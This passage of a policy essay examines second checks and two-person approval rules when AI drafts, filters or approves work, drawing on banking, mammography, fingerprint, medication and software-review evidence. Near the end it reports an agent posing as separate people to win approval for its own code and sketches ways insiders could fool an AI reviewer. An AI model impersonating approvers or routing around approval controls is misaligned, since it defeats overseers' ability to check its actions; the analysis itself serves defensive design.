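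According to the *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, the bank capped the number of alerts so that it could employ fewer investigators, of whom it had about 30. Its staff regularly sampled activity just below the cut-off, and in the year before November 2011 an average of half of what they reviewed led to a report to the authorities. Some employees wanted to lower the cut-off, but in April 2012 the bank stopped the sampling.

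The sampling had worked, but the officials who would have had to pay for more investigators were able to end it. They also hid the caps from the bank's regulator, according to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*. The parent company agreed to a $528 million penalty. Someone outside the team that pays for the checks, such as an internal auditor, should choose the sample and receive the results.

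The sample should also come from all unflagged actions, including those with very low scores. In the German study, the AI missed 13 of the 115 cancers and gave two of those 13, including one aggressive type, a score of 2 out of 10. A sample taken just below the cut-off would have left both out. Random checks can also find errors that ordinary work misses. ISMP cites research by Grasha and colleagues (2001) in which pharmacists randomly checked finished prescriptions awaiting pickup and found errors in 4.2%.

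Random sampling is much better at testing the score than at stopping a particular bad payment. If 300 randomly chosen unflagged payments all prove correct, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate among unflagged payments is below about 1% (roughly three divided by the sample size). Among 10,000 unflagged payments, up to about 100 could still be wrong. An embezzler who sends one fraudulent payment has a 97% chance of avoiding a 3% sample. After 20 fraudulent payments, there is a 46% chance that at least one has been sampled, provided the embezzler cannot predict the selection.

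People may also take the absence of a flag as clearance. Without an AI adviser, the clerk might have phoned the supplier about the new bank details, but with one, the clerk might assume that the AI would have flagged anything suspicious. The German radiologists caught the 13 cancers the AI missed, because they read every image without knowing the AI's score. A company can sample cases to learn how often its AI misses things, and staff who see the results have less reason to assume that an unflagged case is safe.

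Too many flags can cause the opposite problem, where people ignore them. In the German study, the AI flagged 1,223 mammograms to find 102 cancers, or about 11 false alarms for each cancer. The average radiologist raised about nine, so the AI was not unusually bad, but a busy clerk might soon ignore notices that are wrong that often. At U.S. Bank, a 2013 review of wire transfers found that the system had flagged over 57,000 customers, possibly with some duplicates, and that staff had reviewed fewer than 100.

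IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean that people are rubber-stamping or that the agent is usually right. To find out which, a company would have to recheck some of the approved actions.

Publishing a threshold makes it harder for a company to change it quietly to save money. U.S. Bank capped its monitoring alerts to fit its staff numbers, even though an examiner had repeatedly warned against this, so disclosing the caps would probably have ended them sooner. But an insider who knows the threshold can stay just below it. A company can give auditors and regulators the exact threshold and a record of every change, while telling staff only which kinds of action the score covers.

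Some actions should need two people regardless of the AI's score. The cyber agencies' examples of agent actions that need human approval include system resets and "deletion of critical records", according to Cybersecurity Dive. The company in the example could require two people for any payment to a recently changed bank account. The finance manager would then have to approve the $48,000 payment even if the AI gave it a low score.

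The fixed list matters most when the clerk is part of the fraud. A dishonest clerk can dismiss the AI's notice and write that the supplier confirmed the new account by phone. For payments on the list, the company can't let the clerk depart from the AI's advice and must have software enforce the second approval. The AI can still prepare the manager's brief.

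## The case for keeping AI out of the check

A finance manager who works from an AI-written brief sees the emails and account numbers that the AI selected. If the AI overlooked a suspicious email, the manager will probably never open it, and a clerk who relied on the same AI will have missed it for the same reason. Some people therefore want the second check done without AI. They argue that a second opinion is valuable because someone formed it separately. When both people read the same AI summary, one error or act of tampering can mislead them both.

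The FBI made a mistake of this kind in 2004 with much older software. Fox News' *Report No Patriot Act Abuse in FBI Madrid Bomb Probe* describes how FBI experts wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, to the Madrid train bombings through a fingerprint on a bag that had contained detonators. A computer search of the FBI's fingerprint database had proposed Mayfield, one examiner accepted the match, and two more agreed. According to a report by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, a review panel concluded that the first examiner had not fully analyzed the print from the bag before running the search. The power of the computer match and the pressure of a high-profile case then led the examiner to expect the prints to match. The panel believed the two later examinations were "tainted" because those examiners knew the first examiner's conclusion.

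According to slides published by NIST, the Inspector General found no compelling evidence that the FBI's verification procedures had introduced bias into the later examinations, but still recommended blind verification, in which the second examiner does not know what the first concluded.

*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports an experiment in which Taib and colleagues gave radiologists 60 mammograms, including 14 in which the AI had missed a cancer. On those 14, radiologists working without AI caught 71% of the cancers, while those using it caught 39%. If two radiologists' misses were otherwise unrelated, both would miss about 8% of such cancers without AI and about 37% with it. Radiologists using AI did better than those without it on images where the AI had raised a false alarm, so the danger came mainly from cancers the AI failed to flag.

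Tampering matters more for stopping insiders. A dishonest employee who can edit an AI's instructions, or the documents it reads, can mislead both approvers at once. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US lieutenant general, raises a similar concern about nuclear decisions. He warns that errors or deliberate manipulation could spread through connected systems, and that leaders may not know AI has shaped what they are reading. He wants staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

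### Losing the skill to check

People who rely on a machine may also become worse at checking without it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) shows how this could happen even in a well-run organization. While a good automated checker is working, extra human skill catches few more errors, so the organization saves money by cutting back on practice. In the paper's simulation, an organization with a weak checker catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With a strong checker, the figures are 99.3% and 21.5%.

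Staff in the simulation start retraining at once, and after ten periods the gap between the two organizations is six percentage points. Over a long run that includes both working and failed periods, the organization with the strong checker still misses fewer errors (8.8% against 15.0%). The loss of skill is therefore a reason to avoid AI mainly where an organization cannot tolerate a temporary rise in missed errors, or where an attacker could choose when that rise begins.

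Evidence from real work is thinner. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. After the centers introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it, down from 28.4% before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published objections to the study: the patients examined before and after the change differed in ways that affect detection, the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, and the number of adenomas per colonoscopy did not fall significantly.

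A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they had AI and 27.2% after losing it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The trial was too small to rule out a modest decline. Results from experiments in other fields are also mixed. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites one in which programmers with AI access learned less about an unfamiliar software library, but cautions that such results do not establish a lasting loss of skill.

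Regulators in aviation and nuclear power have acted to keep operators in practice without waiting for proof that this is necessary. Gan and Gan recount that in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often, because constant use of automation does not reinforce manual skills. In 2016 a government auditor found that the agency was poorly equipped to know how often pilots did so. The rules for reactor operators are stricter. To keep an active license, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning.

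A second check without AI gives staff this kind of practice as part of their ordinary work. It helps only those who do the checking, so a hospital or bank would have to rotate the duty.

### How a blind check works

In the check that this argument calls for, the second person sees neither the first person's answer nor any AI output until they have recorded a result of their own. For the infusion pump at the Canadian cancer center, it would go like this:

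1. The first nurse asks for a check and names the patient and the pump, but does not mention the rate.
2. The second nurse opens the doctor's order and the record of the solution's concentration. The pharmacy label, with its misleading 28.8, comes later.
3. The second nurse works out the rate and enters it. The software locks the entry.
4. The software compares the two rates. If they differ, both nurses go back to the order.
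5. Any AI comment appears only now.

The first four steps are an ordinary independent double-check. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Understanding when a check adds value to medication processes* lists calculations, even very simple ones, among the tasks where such a check may be most useful. *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks*, a guide from the consultancy Human Reliability, recommends also separating the two checks in time and place, and having people write down a reading instead of just initialing a form. But ISMP cites a 2016 study in which only a quarter of practitioners considered independence essential and three-quarters preferred to check together.

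If examiners are asked to verify only the prints that a colleague has matched, the request itself tells them what the colleague concluded. The Inspector General's reforms therefore included decoy non-matches, which are pairs of prints from different people mixed in with the real work. A hospital could do the same with simulated orders containing known errors, kept well away from real patients. The results would also show whether staff can still find errors without help.

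A blind check is harder when there is no number to compare. Suppose an AI agent proposes a command to delete an old customer database. The second engineer could start from the original request and write down which database should be deleted, who still uses it and what must be kept before opening the agent's command. The FBI adopted a similar order after the Mayfield case. According to slides published by NIST, examiners must document their analysis of the crime-scene print before looking at a suspect's, and separately record any feature they relied on that differs from that analysis.

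### Where AI has already been

The hardest problem for this view is that AI may have drafted the order, sorted the queue or summarized the patient's history before either person began work. "Keeping AI out" can then mean three different things.

Keeping AI out of the check can mean keeping it out of the whole process, so that no AI drafts, sorts or summarizes anything. A small charity that types in payments from paper invoices could manage this, although its suppliers may use AI to write them. For large organizations it is mostly too late. Shanahan considers it "all but certain" that AI will enter systems connected to nuclear command, and notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications. The 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi on human control covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not how AI may shape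 the information behind that decision.

A more modest aim is to let the first person use AI freely but give the second person no AI help while checking. Almost any organization can do this by switching off the assistant on the checker's screen. This stops the AI from suggesting an answer during the check, but an earlier AI error can still get through. If an AI copied the wrong weight into a patient's summary and the second nurse calculates the dose from that summary, the dose will be wrong even though the nurse's arithmetic is correct.

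The third possibility is to keep AI out of the second checker's evidence, so that the checker relies only on records that no AI has written, selected or summarized. This meaning fits the argument best, but it takes more work. If an AI drafted a drug order, the checker can't use the order as a source and has to consult the patient's measured weight, the laboratory results and the treatment protocol. If an AI also wrote the only notes of the consultation, the checker may have to ask the doctor or the patient. An organization therefore has to decide beforehand which original records to keep, and has to label whatever AI has written. This is practical for chemotherapy or a large payment, but would be hard to do for every check.

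Human Reliability's guide gives a small example of why the original matters. Its writer had used an AI model to find research, and the model invented a paper, with a journal and page numbers. When the writer asked about the paper, the model described its method and results in detail. A reader looked for the paper, could not find it, and told the writer.

For payments, the original has to come from a source the first person does not control. If the clerk supplies a forged invoice, a manager who reads it carefully is still relying on the clerk's evidence.

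Sorting is harder to undo, because a machine that chooses the cases also changes what the checker sees. Forensic Resources' *Inspector General's Report on the FBI Mayfield Error* points out that a search of an enormous fingerprint database can turn up a confusingly similar print from the wrong person. The examiner then faces a much harder comparison than with a print chosen at random. Similarly, if an AI has already removed the obviously bad payments, the remaining errors will tend to look like good payments. Hiding the AI's scores and adding some randomly chosen cases would help, but a machine would still have chosen most of the cases.

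### What exclusion gives up, and AI as a third check

The main objection to excluding AI is that it would catch some of the errors people miss. In the German breast-screening study by Lehnen and colleagues, the AI alone detected 89% of the cancers and the average radiologist about 76%. For invasive lobular cancer, a type that radiologists often missed, the AI found 13 of 14 and the average radiologist seven. Two people can also share a blind spot without AI, as the two nurses did when they relied on the pharmacy label. Software working from the doctor's order would never use that label. An organization that bans AI to keep its checks independent may therefore be excluding the checker that differs most from its staff.

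This is a strong objection to a total ban, but the AI can still catch those errors if it runs afterward as a separate third check, as it did in the German study. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes a Hungarian screening service that did something similar. Two radiologists read each mammogram with "strictly no AI involvement". If they decided a woman needed no further tests but the AI flagged her images, another radiologist reviewed them. The service found 24 more cancers, an increase of 7%, and recalled 70 more women. The software's maker, Kheiron Medical Technologies, employed some of the researchers.

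The extra readings added 4–6% to the radiologists' workload. In routine use the AI flagged 1,186 of 15,953 cases, and the additional review found 11 cancers, or about one for every 108 flags. In a simulation, a stricter setting flagged 457 cases and still found ten of the 11 cancers.

In the Hungarian service, the AI could send a case back to a person but could not cancel a recall that people had decided on. Under a similar rule for payments, the AI could hold a transfer that the clerk and manager had both approved, but it could not release one that either had refused. An insider who tampered with the AI could then at most stop it from holding a transfer, and would still need the manager's approval.

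A third check is useful only if people respond well to it. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, a study of 50,000 women in England's NHS, found that the radiologists who settled disagreements overruled many of the AI's false alarms, but also some correct warnings about cancers that were detected later. People may also check less carefully if they expect a machine to catch what they miss. An organization can test for this by comparing how many planted errors its staff find before and after it adds the third check.

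This kind of separation has some prominent supporters in medicine. The AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued for distinct roles for AI and radiologists, according to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). Rajpurkar said that radiologists "don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves". In one arrangement they propose, the doctor begins the diagnosis and the AI does complementary work, such as drafting the report. They do not want to exclude AI, though, and another arrangement leaves some cases entirely to it.

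Reading a scan without AI first may also protect doctors in court. AJMC (2026) describes an experiment in which mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. They sided with the patient more often when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's flag, than when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it.

The design still needs two qualified people with enough time to work separately. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service suggests that someone working alone do both checks, with a gap between them. ISMP also considers delayed self-checking useful, although people are better at finding other people's errors than their own. A gap may help an honest nurse notice a slip, but it doesn't stop an insider from approving the same fraud twice.

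## The case for letting an AI be one of the two approvers

A programmer who maintains a software project alone has no colleague to approve changes, and a colleague with 40 requests waiting may approve them without reading them. An AI reviewer could give the second approval in both cases. Supporters of this arrangement compare the AI with the second check an organization actually gets, which can be much worse than the one its procedures describe.

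Many software projects accept a change only after someone other than its author has approved it, and programmers can already try using an AI as that approver. GitHub's *Generative AI-enabled compliance for software development* (2023) described a possible AI helper that would give such changes "an objective set of eyes" as part of separating duties between people. Since September 1, 2026, GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, has been able to give an approval that counts toward the requirement.

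### Tired colleagues and absent ones

In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, told The Register that people who have to approve one agent action after another start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, he compared them with emergency-room nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but eventually miss a real emergency after weeks of false alarms.

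Brandwine's remedy was to set fixed limits on what each agent can do and keep a named person responsible for the agent throughout. It did not include an AI approver. Three months earlier, Amazon had added human approvals, the senior engineers' sign-offs that The Decoder reported.

The criticism still helps the case for an AI approver, because software does not get tired. Suppose a colleague catches 90% of errors when reading properly and 10% when clicking through. If they read properly a quarter of the time, they catch 30% overall, half as many as an AI that always catches 60%. The colleague would have to read properly more than five times in eight to do better than the AI. To find out which approver is better, an organization has to measure how many errors each one catches.

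An AI can also read more than a human reviewer. In August 2026 GitHub (2026) removed a limit that had kept Copilot from reviewing changes of more than 300 files or 20,000 lines. A colleague reading an assumed 400 lines an hour would need 50 hours to read 20,000 lines, and few would do it. Copilot can also look through the rest of the project to see what a change might affect. A review usually takes less than 30 seconds, according to GitHub, and typically costs between five cents and five dollars in AI credits, depending on its depth.

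For small projects, the main argument for an AI approver is that one is available. A lone maintainer has to choose between an AI's review and no review at all. SLSA, a security standard for how organizations produce software, has a two-party review requirement that was controversial among its own contributors. They considered it the strongest control against many kinds of tampering with source code, and one of the first that large companies adopt, but very difficult for small projects.

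An AI approver is also harder than a junior colleague to talk out of an objection. Copilot can't see an author's replies to its comments, although other people can, so insisting has no effect on it.

Finally, an organization can test an AI approver much more thoroughly than a person. It could insert 1,000 known errors into old changes, run the AI reviewer on all of them and count the misses, a test too long to give a human reviewer. But the result holds only for the version tested. GitHub chooses the models that Copilot's reviewer uses and does not let customers switch them, so a company that tests the reviewer in March may be using a different model by October.

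### What GitHub changed

GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* announced that every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve. This assessment is only advice and does not count toward the approvals a project requires. Administrators can also turn on a feature, off by default and still in public preview, that lets Copilot submit an approval that counts the same as a teammate's.

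Administrators can limit the feature at three levels. A large company with several organizations on GitHub can forbid counted approvals everywhere or let each organization decide. An organization can allow them in all its projects, in some or in none, or leave the choice to each project's administrators. Project administrators can also choose which file paths Copilot may approve. They might let it approve changes to help pages but not to payment code.

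If anyone adds new commits (saved changes) after Copilot approves, GitHub cancels the approval and someone has to request another review. An author therefore can't get a harmless version approved and then swap in a different one.

However, Copilot skips some types of file, including those that list the outside packages a program depends on. One new line in such a file can bring in a lot of code written by strangers, so a project should keep these files out of the paths Copilot may approve. GitHub also warns that Copilot can miss problems and tells users to supplement its feedback with a human review. That advice is hard to reconcile with a setting that lets Copilot's approval replace a colleague's.

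### Two rules that require people

At Level 4, the highest level for source code, version 1.2 of SLSA requires two "trusted persons" to agree to every change to a protected part of a project. SLSA's *Source* defines a trusted person as a human whom the organization has authorized to propose and approve changes, so Copilot can comment on a change at this level but cannot be one of the two. The two can be the person who uploads the change and a reviewer, or two reviewers. They must agree to the final version, including any changes made during the review.

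SLSA allows for a "trusted robot", which is automation that an organization authorizes to act in defined circumstances. The organization may give the robot a permanent exception that lets it merge changes without review by two people. SLSA's examples are bots that move code between projects and Dependabot, a GitHub tool that updates the packages a program uses.

SLSA's exception lets a robot's own contributions skip review, but it does not make the robot a reviewer of anyone else's work. Supporters of AI approval might ask why it can't do both, but the two roles require different kinds of trust. A bot that copies files does a narrow job, and its owner can predict what it will produce. A reviewer has to judge whatever someone else has written, and the author may be trying to deceive it.

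European law requires two human approvers for one use of AI. Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act covers systems that identify people at a distance, such as software that matches faces in camera footage with a database. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an organization may not act on a match until at least two "natural persons" (human beings) have separately verified and confirmed it. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority, and the system's logs must identify them. These two people are in addition to the AI that proposed the match.

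The rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but only where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate. Police and border agencies are among the most likely users of these systems, so the exception could remove much of the rule's effect.

The rule will not apply until December 2, 2027. It was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but a July 2026 law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it, as DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight as reasons for easing the burden on companies. Systems already on the market when the rule takes effect are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if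 their design stays the same.

Neither text forbids GitHub's new feature. SLSA binds only organizations that want to claim its levels, and Article 14(5) does not cover code or payments. SLSA presents Level 4 partly as protection against insider threats, while the European rule protects people from the consequences of a wrong match. An AI approver with a very low error rate would weaken the argument for requiring two people to check a match, but it would do much less to address the insider threat of one person acting alone.

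### One person, an agent and an AI reviewer

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to change how a company's payroll program calculates overtime. The agent writes the change and an AI reviewer approves it, so the log lists no person as author or approver. The company then underpays 3,000 people.

The engineer is the obvious person to hold responsible. At Amazon, each agent has its own identity, and the log records when an agent acted on behalf of a named person. Brandwine calls this "accountability end to end". Whoever deployed an agent must answer for any outage its scripts cause. By that standard, the engineer is responsible for the payroll change even if they never read it.

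The AI reviewer needs someone responsible for it as well. The best candidate is the administrator who let its approvals count and included the payroll code in the permitted paths. But the administrator approved a policy, perhaps months earlier, and never saw this change. They can fairly answer for choosing the paths, testing the reviewer and monitoring its mistakes, but they can't explain why the company accepted this particular calculation. The supplier is unlikely to answer for that decision if it has told customers, as GitHub has, to add a human review.

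Under the usual two-person rule, the second approver is accountable for the particular decision. When an AI takes that role, the second person is accountable instead for the general rule under which the decision was approved. That may be acceptable for a spelling correction on a help page. For payroll, the company would be giving up a second person's accountability for each decision, and it should make that choice deliberately.

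The difference also shows in the formula for enforcing dual authorization, which counts the people responsible for the approving accounts and requires at least two. If the company names the administrator as responsible for the AI reviewer, the count comes to two and the formula is satisfied, although only the engineer knew about the change. NIST's control closes this gap by requiring approval from two authorized individuals. SLSA's definition has the same effect, as these combinations show:

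| Who writes the change | Who approves it | Does it meet SLSA Level 4? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Colleague | Yes |
| Engineer | Copilot | No, only one person has agreed |
| Engineer's agent | Engineer and Copilot | No, only one person has agreed |
| Engineer's agent | Colleague | Only if the engineer counts as the uploader |
| Engineer's agent | Engineer and colleague | Yes |

In the fourth case, an agent uploads a change under its own identity, so no person has uploaded it. A strict reading of Level 4 then requires both the engineer and the colleague to review the change.

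GitHub requires "another reviewer" to approve a change that someone has requested from Copilot's agent, but does not say that the reviewer must be a person. If Copilot can be that reviewer, a change it wrote could be merged without any counted human approval. Since August 2026, Copilot has been able to give its own agent's changes a full review. An engineer can pass the review's suggestions back to the agent, which can add the corrections to the same change. The corrections cancel any earlier approval, but Copilot can then review the new version.

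IBM has criticized the opposite arrangement, in which a person approves the output of an automated process at the end. According to The Next Web, IBM calls this "liability laundering" and wants people to be accountable at every stage of an AI system's development. A company could launder liability just as easily with an AI approver, by pointing to an approval that nobody in particular is responsible for.

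### Keeping the AI approver separate

Naming someone responsible for the AI reviewer does not make it independent of the person whose work it checks. SLSA's definition of a trusted robot contains a useful test, which is that nobody can unilaterally influence the robot's identity or code. The same test can apply to any pair of approvals. Let C(a) be the set of people who can influence approval a by acting alone. Two approvals a and b are under separate control only if

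C(a) ∩ C(b) = ∅

so no single person appears in both sets. For an AI reviewer, the set includes anyone who can change its settings, its instructions or the software it runs on. An engineer who proposes a change and also administers the reviewer fails the test immediately.

Even an engineer with no administrative rights may be able to influence Copilot's review of their own change. Copilot reads the project's instructions for reviewers from the author's version of the project, which may include the author's own edits to those instructions. GitHub presents this as a convenience because programmers can try new instructions before adopting them, but it weakens a two-person rule. Keeping the instruction files out of the paths Copilot may approve would help, because someone else would then have to agree to any edit.

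The author can also influence how closely Copilot reviews a change. Copilot offers a fast review and a more thorough one, and whoever requests the review can override the project's default level. A company that counts Copilot's approval would want to fix the level itself, at least for changes that affect security.

Repeated attempts are another way around an AI approver. Suppose it wrongly approves a certain bad change 10% of the time, and each attempt is independent. An insider who keeps resubmitting the change with trivial edits has a 41% chance of at least one approval in five attempts and 65% in ten. Results for nearly identical changes would probably be correlated, so the real figures would be lower. But a human colleague would become suspicious well before the tenth request. An organization can get a similar effect by requiring a person to intervene after the AI has declined a change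 once or twice.

Separate accounts do not guarantee separate information either. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that Amazon attributed one of its retail outages to an engineer following "inaccurate advice that an AI agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". An AI reviewer that consulted the same wiki might have approved the change for the same reason. On GitHub, Copilot's coding agent and its reviewer share a project's configuration for connections to outside tools and documents.

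An approval system must also verify who is approving. Brandwine observed that an agent without permission for one step may look for another route to the same goal. An agent that lacks an approval is in that position. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which an agent posed as separate people to press for approval of its own code, though a human maintainer refused to approve it. An agent could easily defeat a system this way if any new account counted as a second reviewer, so only accounts that the organization registered beforehand should be able to approve anything.

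Insiders also face different risks with a human approver than with an AI. Brandwine pointed out that people fear losing their jobs or going to jail, and agents do not. An embezzler who tries to recruit a colleague takes a considerable risk, because the colleague may refuse and report it, while a failed attempt to mislead an AI reviewer may leave only an entry in a log that nobody reads. The AI can't take a bribe, but an insider risks very little by trying to fool it unless the organization investigates failed attempts.

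### Where an AI's approval could count

The case for an AI approver is strongest where the two-person rule exists mainly to catch mistakes, the possible harm is small and the alternative is a person signing in a hurry. Microsoft offers AI approvals for office requests, such as travel that complies with policy, stays within budget and is booked in advance. Ordinary code could check most of those conditions. Microsoft also suggests using AI to approve contracts that are complete and meet formatting standards. This is riskier because such a contract can still be a bad deal. An approval would mean little unless the AI had been told what the company wanted from the contract.

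Some organizations use the AI's review without counting it as an approval. The Ministry of Justice's *Copilot code review*, a guide for a software team in the UK government, tells developers to consider Copilot's comments but keeps the existing approval process. The team hopes that Copilot will catch problems earlier and reduce reviewers' work. But it still has to find a human colleague to approve each change, and avoiding that is the main attraction of an AI approver.

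As a compromise, an organization can count the AI's approval only for named types of change and have a person check a random sample of those changes afterward. If the sample shows that the AI misses fewer errors than human second approvers did, the organization can add more types. It should still require two human approvers for changes to the approval rules, to the AI's instructions and to anything an insider could profit from. Otherwise the AI could approve a change that gives it more authority.

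An AI approver clearly helps a lone maintainer guard against mistakes, because it may catch errors that nobody else would see. It offers much less protection against someone who steals the maintainer's password. The maintainer also administers the AI approver, so the thief could change its settings or remove the requirement for its approval.

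## Evidence from medication on how much a second check catches

A second person's check is worth protecting if it catches enough errors. Hospitals are a good place to measure this because researchers can watch a nurse prepare a drug and then compare what they saw with the patient's chart. For decades, many hospitals have required two nurses to check high-risk drugs, but until recently few researchers had tested whether the second nurse makes a difference.

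*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama and colleagues, 2019) is a systematic review of 13 studies, ten of them observational. The reviewers rated three of the 13 as good. One of these linked double-checks to significantly fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses did the checks. None of the 13 looked at harm to patients, and only three reported whether the checks were independent or primed. The reviewers concluded that there was not enough evidence to tell whether double-checking works.

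ISMP read the same evidence more favorably in its reply, *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, which counted two of the three good studies as support for double-checks. One followed 32 nurses in a Finnish hospital and found fewer errors with double-checks, but did not define the term. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) was a simulation in which 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses treated a patient with sepsis.

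The simulation contained two planted errors. When the vial held the wrong drug, 54% of the single-check group and everyone in the double-check group noticed. When the dose was wrong for the patient's weight, two of 22 pairs caught it with a single check and seven of 21 with a double-check. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time. In some of the 14 double-check pairs that missed the wrong dose, the first nurse had doubts, but the second gave false reassurance or hurried the first along.

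ISMP also cites much higher figures, mostly from pharmacies. In one pharmacy, an independent check caught 95% of dispensing errors and cut the error rate from 5% to 0.25%. In another study, checkers found 95% of the errors planted in medication carts and sample orders, however busy they were. Most of these checks compared finished work with a written order, which is easier than checking a drug at the bedside while a colleague is still preparing it. During anesthesia, a second person caught 58% of errors.

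In a 2010 simulation on ISMP's list, second nurses using a general checklist caught 15% of errors in which the drug was meant for a different patient. When the checklist included a specific instruction to verify the patient's identifiers, they caught 80%. That instruction specified what to compare but not what the nurses would find, so it did not prime them to expect a particular result.

### Double-checks on real wards

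Westbrook, an Australian patient-safety researcher, argues in *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (2026) that hospitals should stop requiring double-checks of drugs. The argument relies heavily on two studies by Westbrook's own team, one on real wards and one in a simulation.

For the first study, trained observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a Sydney children's hospital in 2016 and recorded how they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who did not know which doses had received a second check compared these records with the patients' charts. Any departure, other than in timing, from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy counted as an error.

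The hospital required an independent double-check for 3,563 of these doses, and its policy explained step by step how to do one. Nurses independently double-checked 36 of the doses (1.0%) and did a primed check on 3,296 (92.5%). The remaining 231 doses had an incomplete check or none.

Nurses made about 72 errors per 100 doses with a second check and 71 without. After adjustment for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds ratio was 0.89 (1 means no difference). But the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.65 to 1.21, because few doses lacked a check. The required checks may have done nothing, or may have cut the odds of an error by as much as a third. Only 36 checks were independent, too few to show whether independent checks work.

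Double-checking was optional for the other 1,577 doses, which included lower-risk drugs such as skin creams, vitamins and oral antibiotics. Nurses asked for a second check on 416 of them and made 29 errors per 100 of those doses, compared with 37 per 100 when they worked alone. The odds ratio was 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95), and most of the difference came from wrong doses.

Only seven of the 416 optional checks were independent, so priming cannot fully explain why the required checks seemed to achieve so little. One possible explanation is that a nurse who chooses to call a colleague has a particular doubt, which the colleague then checks closely. Nurses with less than two years' experience asked for optional checks more often, which fits this explanation.

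The study cannot prove it, though, because the nurses decided when to ask for a second check. They asked more often when they were not multitasking, and a nurse who has time to find a colleague may also have time to prepare the dose carefully. Statistical adjustment removes only the differences the observers recorded. The nurses also knew someone was watching, which may have made them follow the policy more closely.

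The time spent on checks is easier to measure. A check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses. The team estimated that the hospital spent 133 nurse-hours a day on required checks, which cost about A$2.7 million a year, not counting the time nurses spent looking for a colleague. If the optional checks did prevent eight errors per 100 doses, and each check took the 5.5 minutes typical for drugs not given into a vein, the second nurse spent about 70 minutes for each error prevented.

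The odds that nurses did a required check were 28% lower with an electronic chart than with a paper one, possibly because both nurses had to log on to sign. In a survey by Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson (2026), *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines*, a safety officer at an English hospital said nurses there felt that they could not support a mandatory second check because logging in would take too long.

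Other barriers would remain even if signing were easy. In *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a second nurse, or because the drug seemed safe. Even in a quiet simulation, reported in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff handling an opioid dose completed a median of one of the seven items in the double-check. Fewer than half checked the dose, which was the item completed most often.

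Westbrook also cites a 2024 study by Leah Konwinski and colleagues of an American pediatric intensive care unit that stopped requiring double-checks for high-risk drugs. Over 40 months and nearly 38,000 doses, reported errors, deaths and length of stay did not change significantly. The result on errors is weaker than it sounds, because staff can report only the errors they notice, and without a second nurse there is one fewer person to notice them.

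### A randomized test of independent checks

In March 2026 Westbrook's team published a simulation that tested whether independent double-checks catch more errors than single checks, which the study on the Sydney wards could not test. In 41 two-hour sessions, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs. Each pair prepared some sets of drugs with single checks and others with independent double-checks, in random order. The researchers planted errors, giving the nurses 640 chances to detect one across 1,160 doses.

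Independent double-checks caught 77.7% of the errors, compared with 66.3% for single checks. After statistical adjustment, the relative improvement was 11% (confidence interval 1% to 21%), so the true benefit could be very small. The double-checks took about five minutes longer for each set of drugs.

The gain appeared only among experienced nurses, as the table shows. Its last column gives the share of errors that two nurses would catch if each did as well as a nurse checking alone and they missed errors independently.

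| Nurses | Single check | Independent double-check | Two unrelated checks (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |

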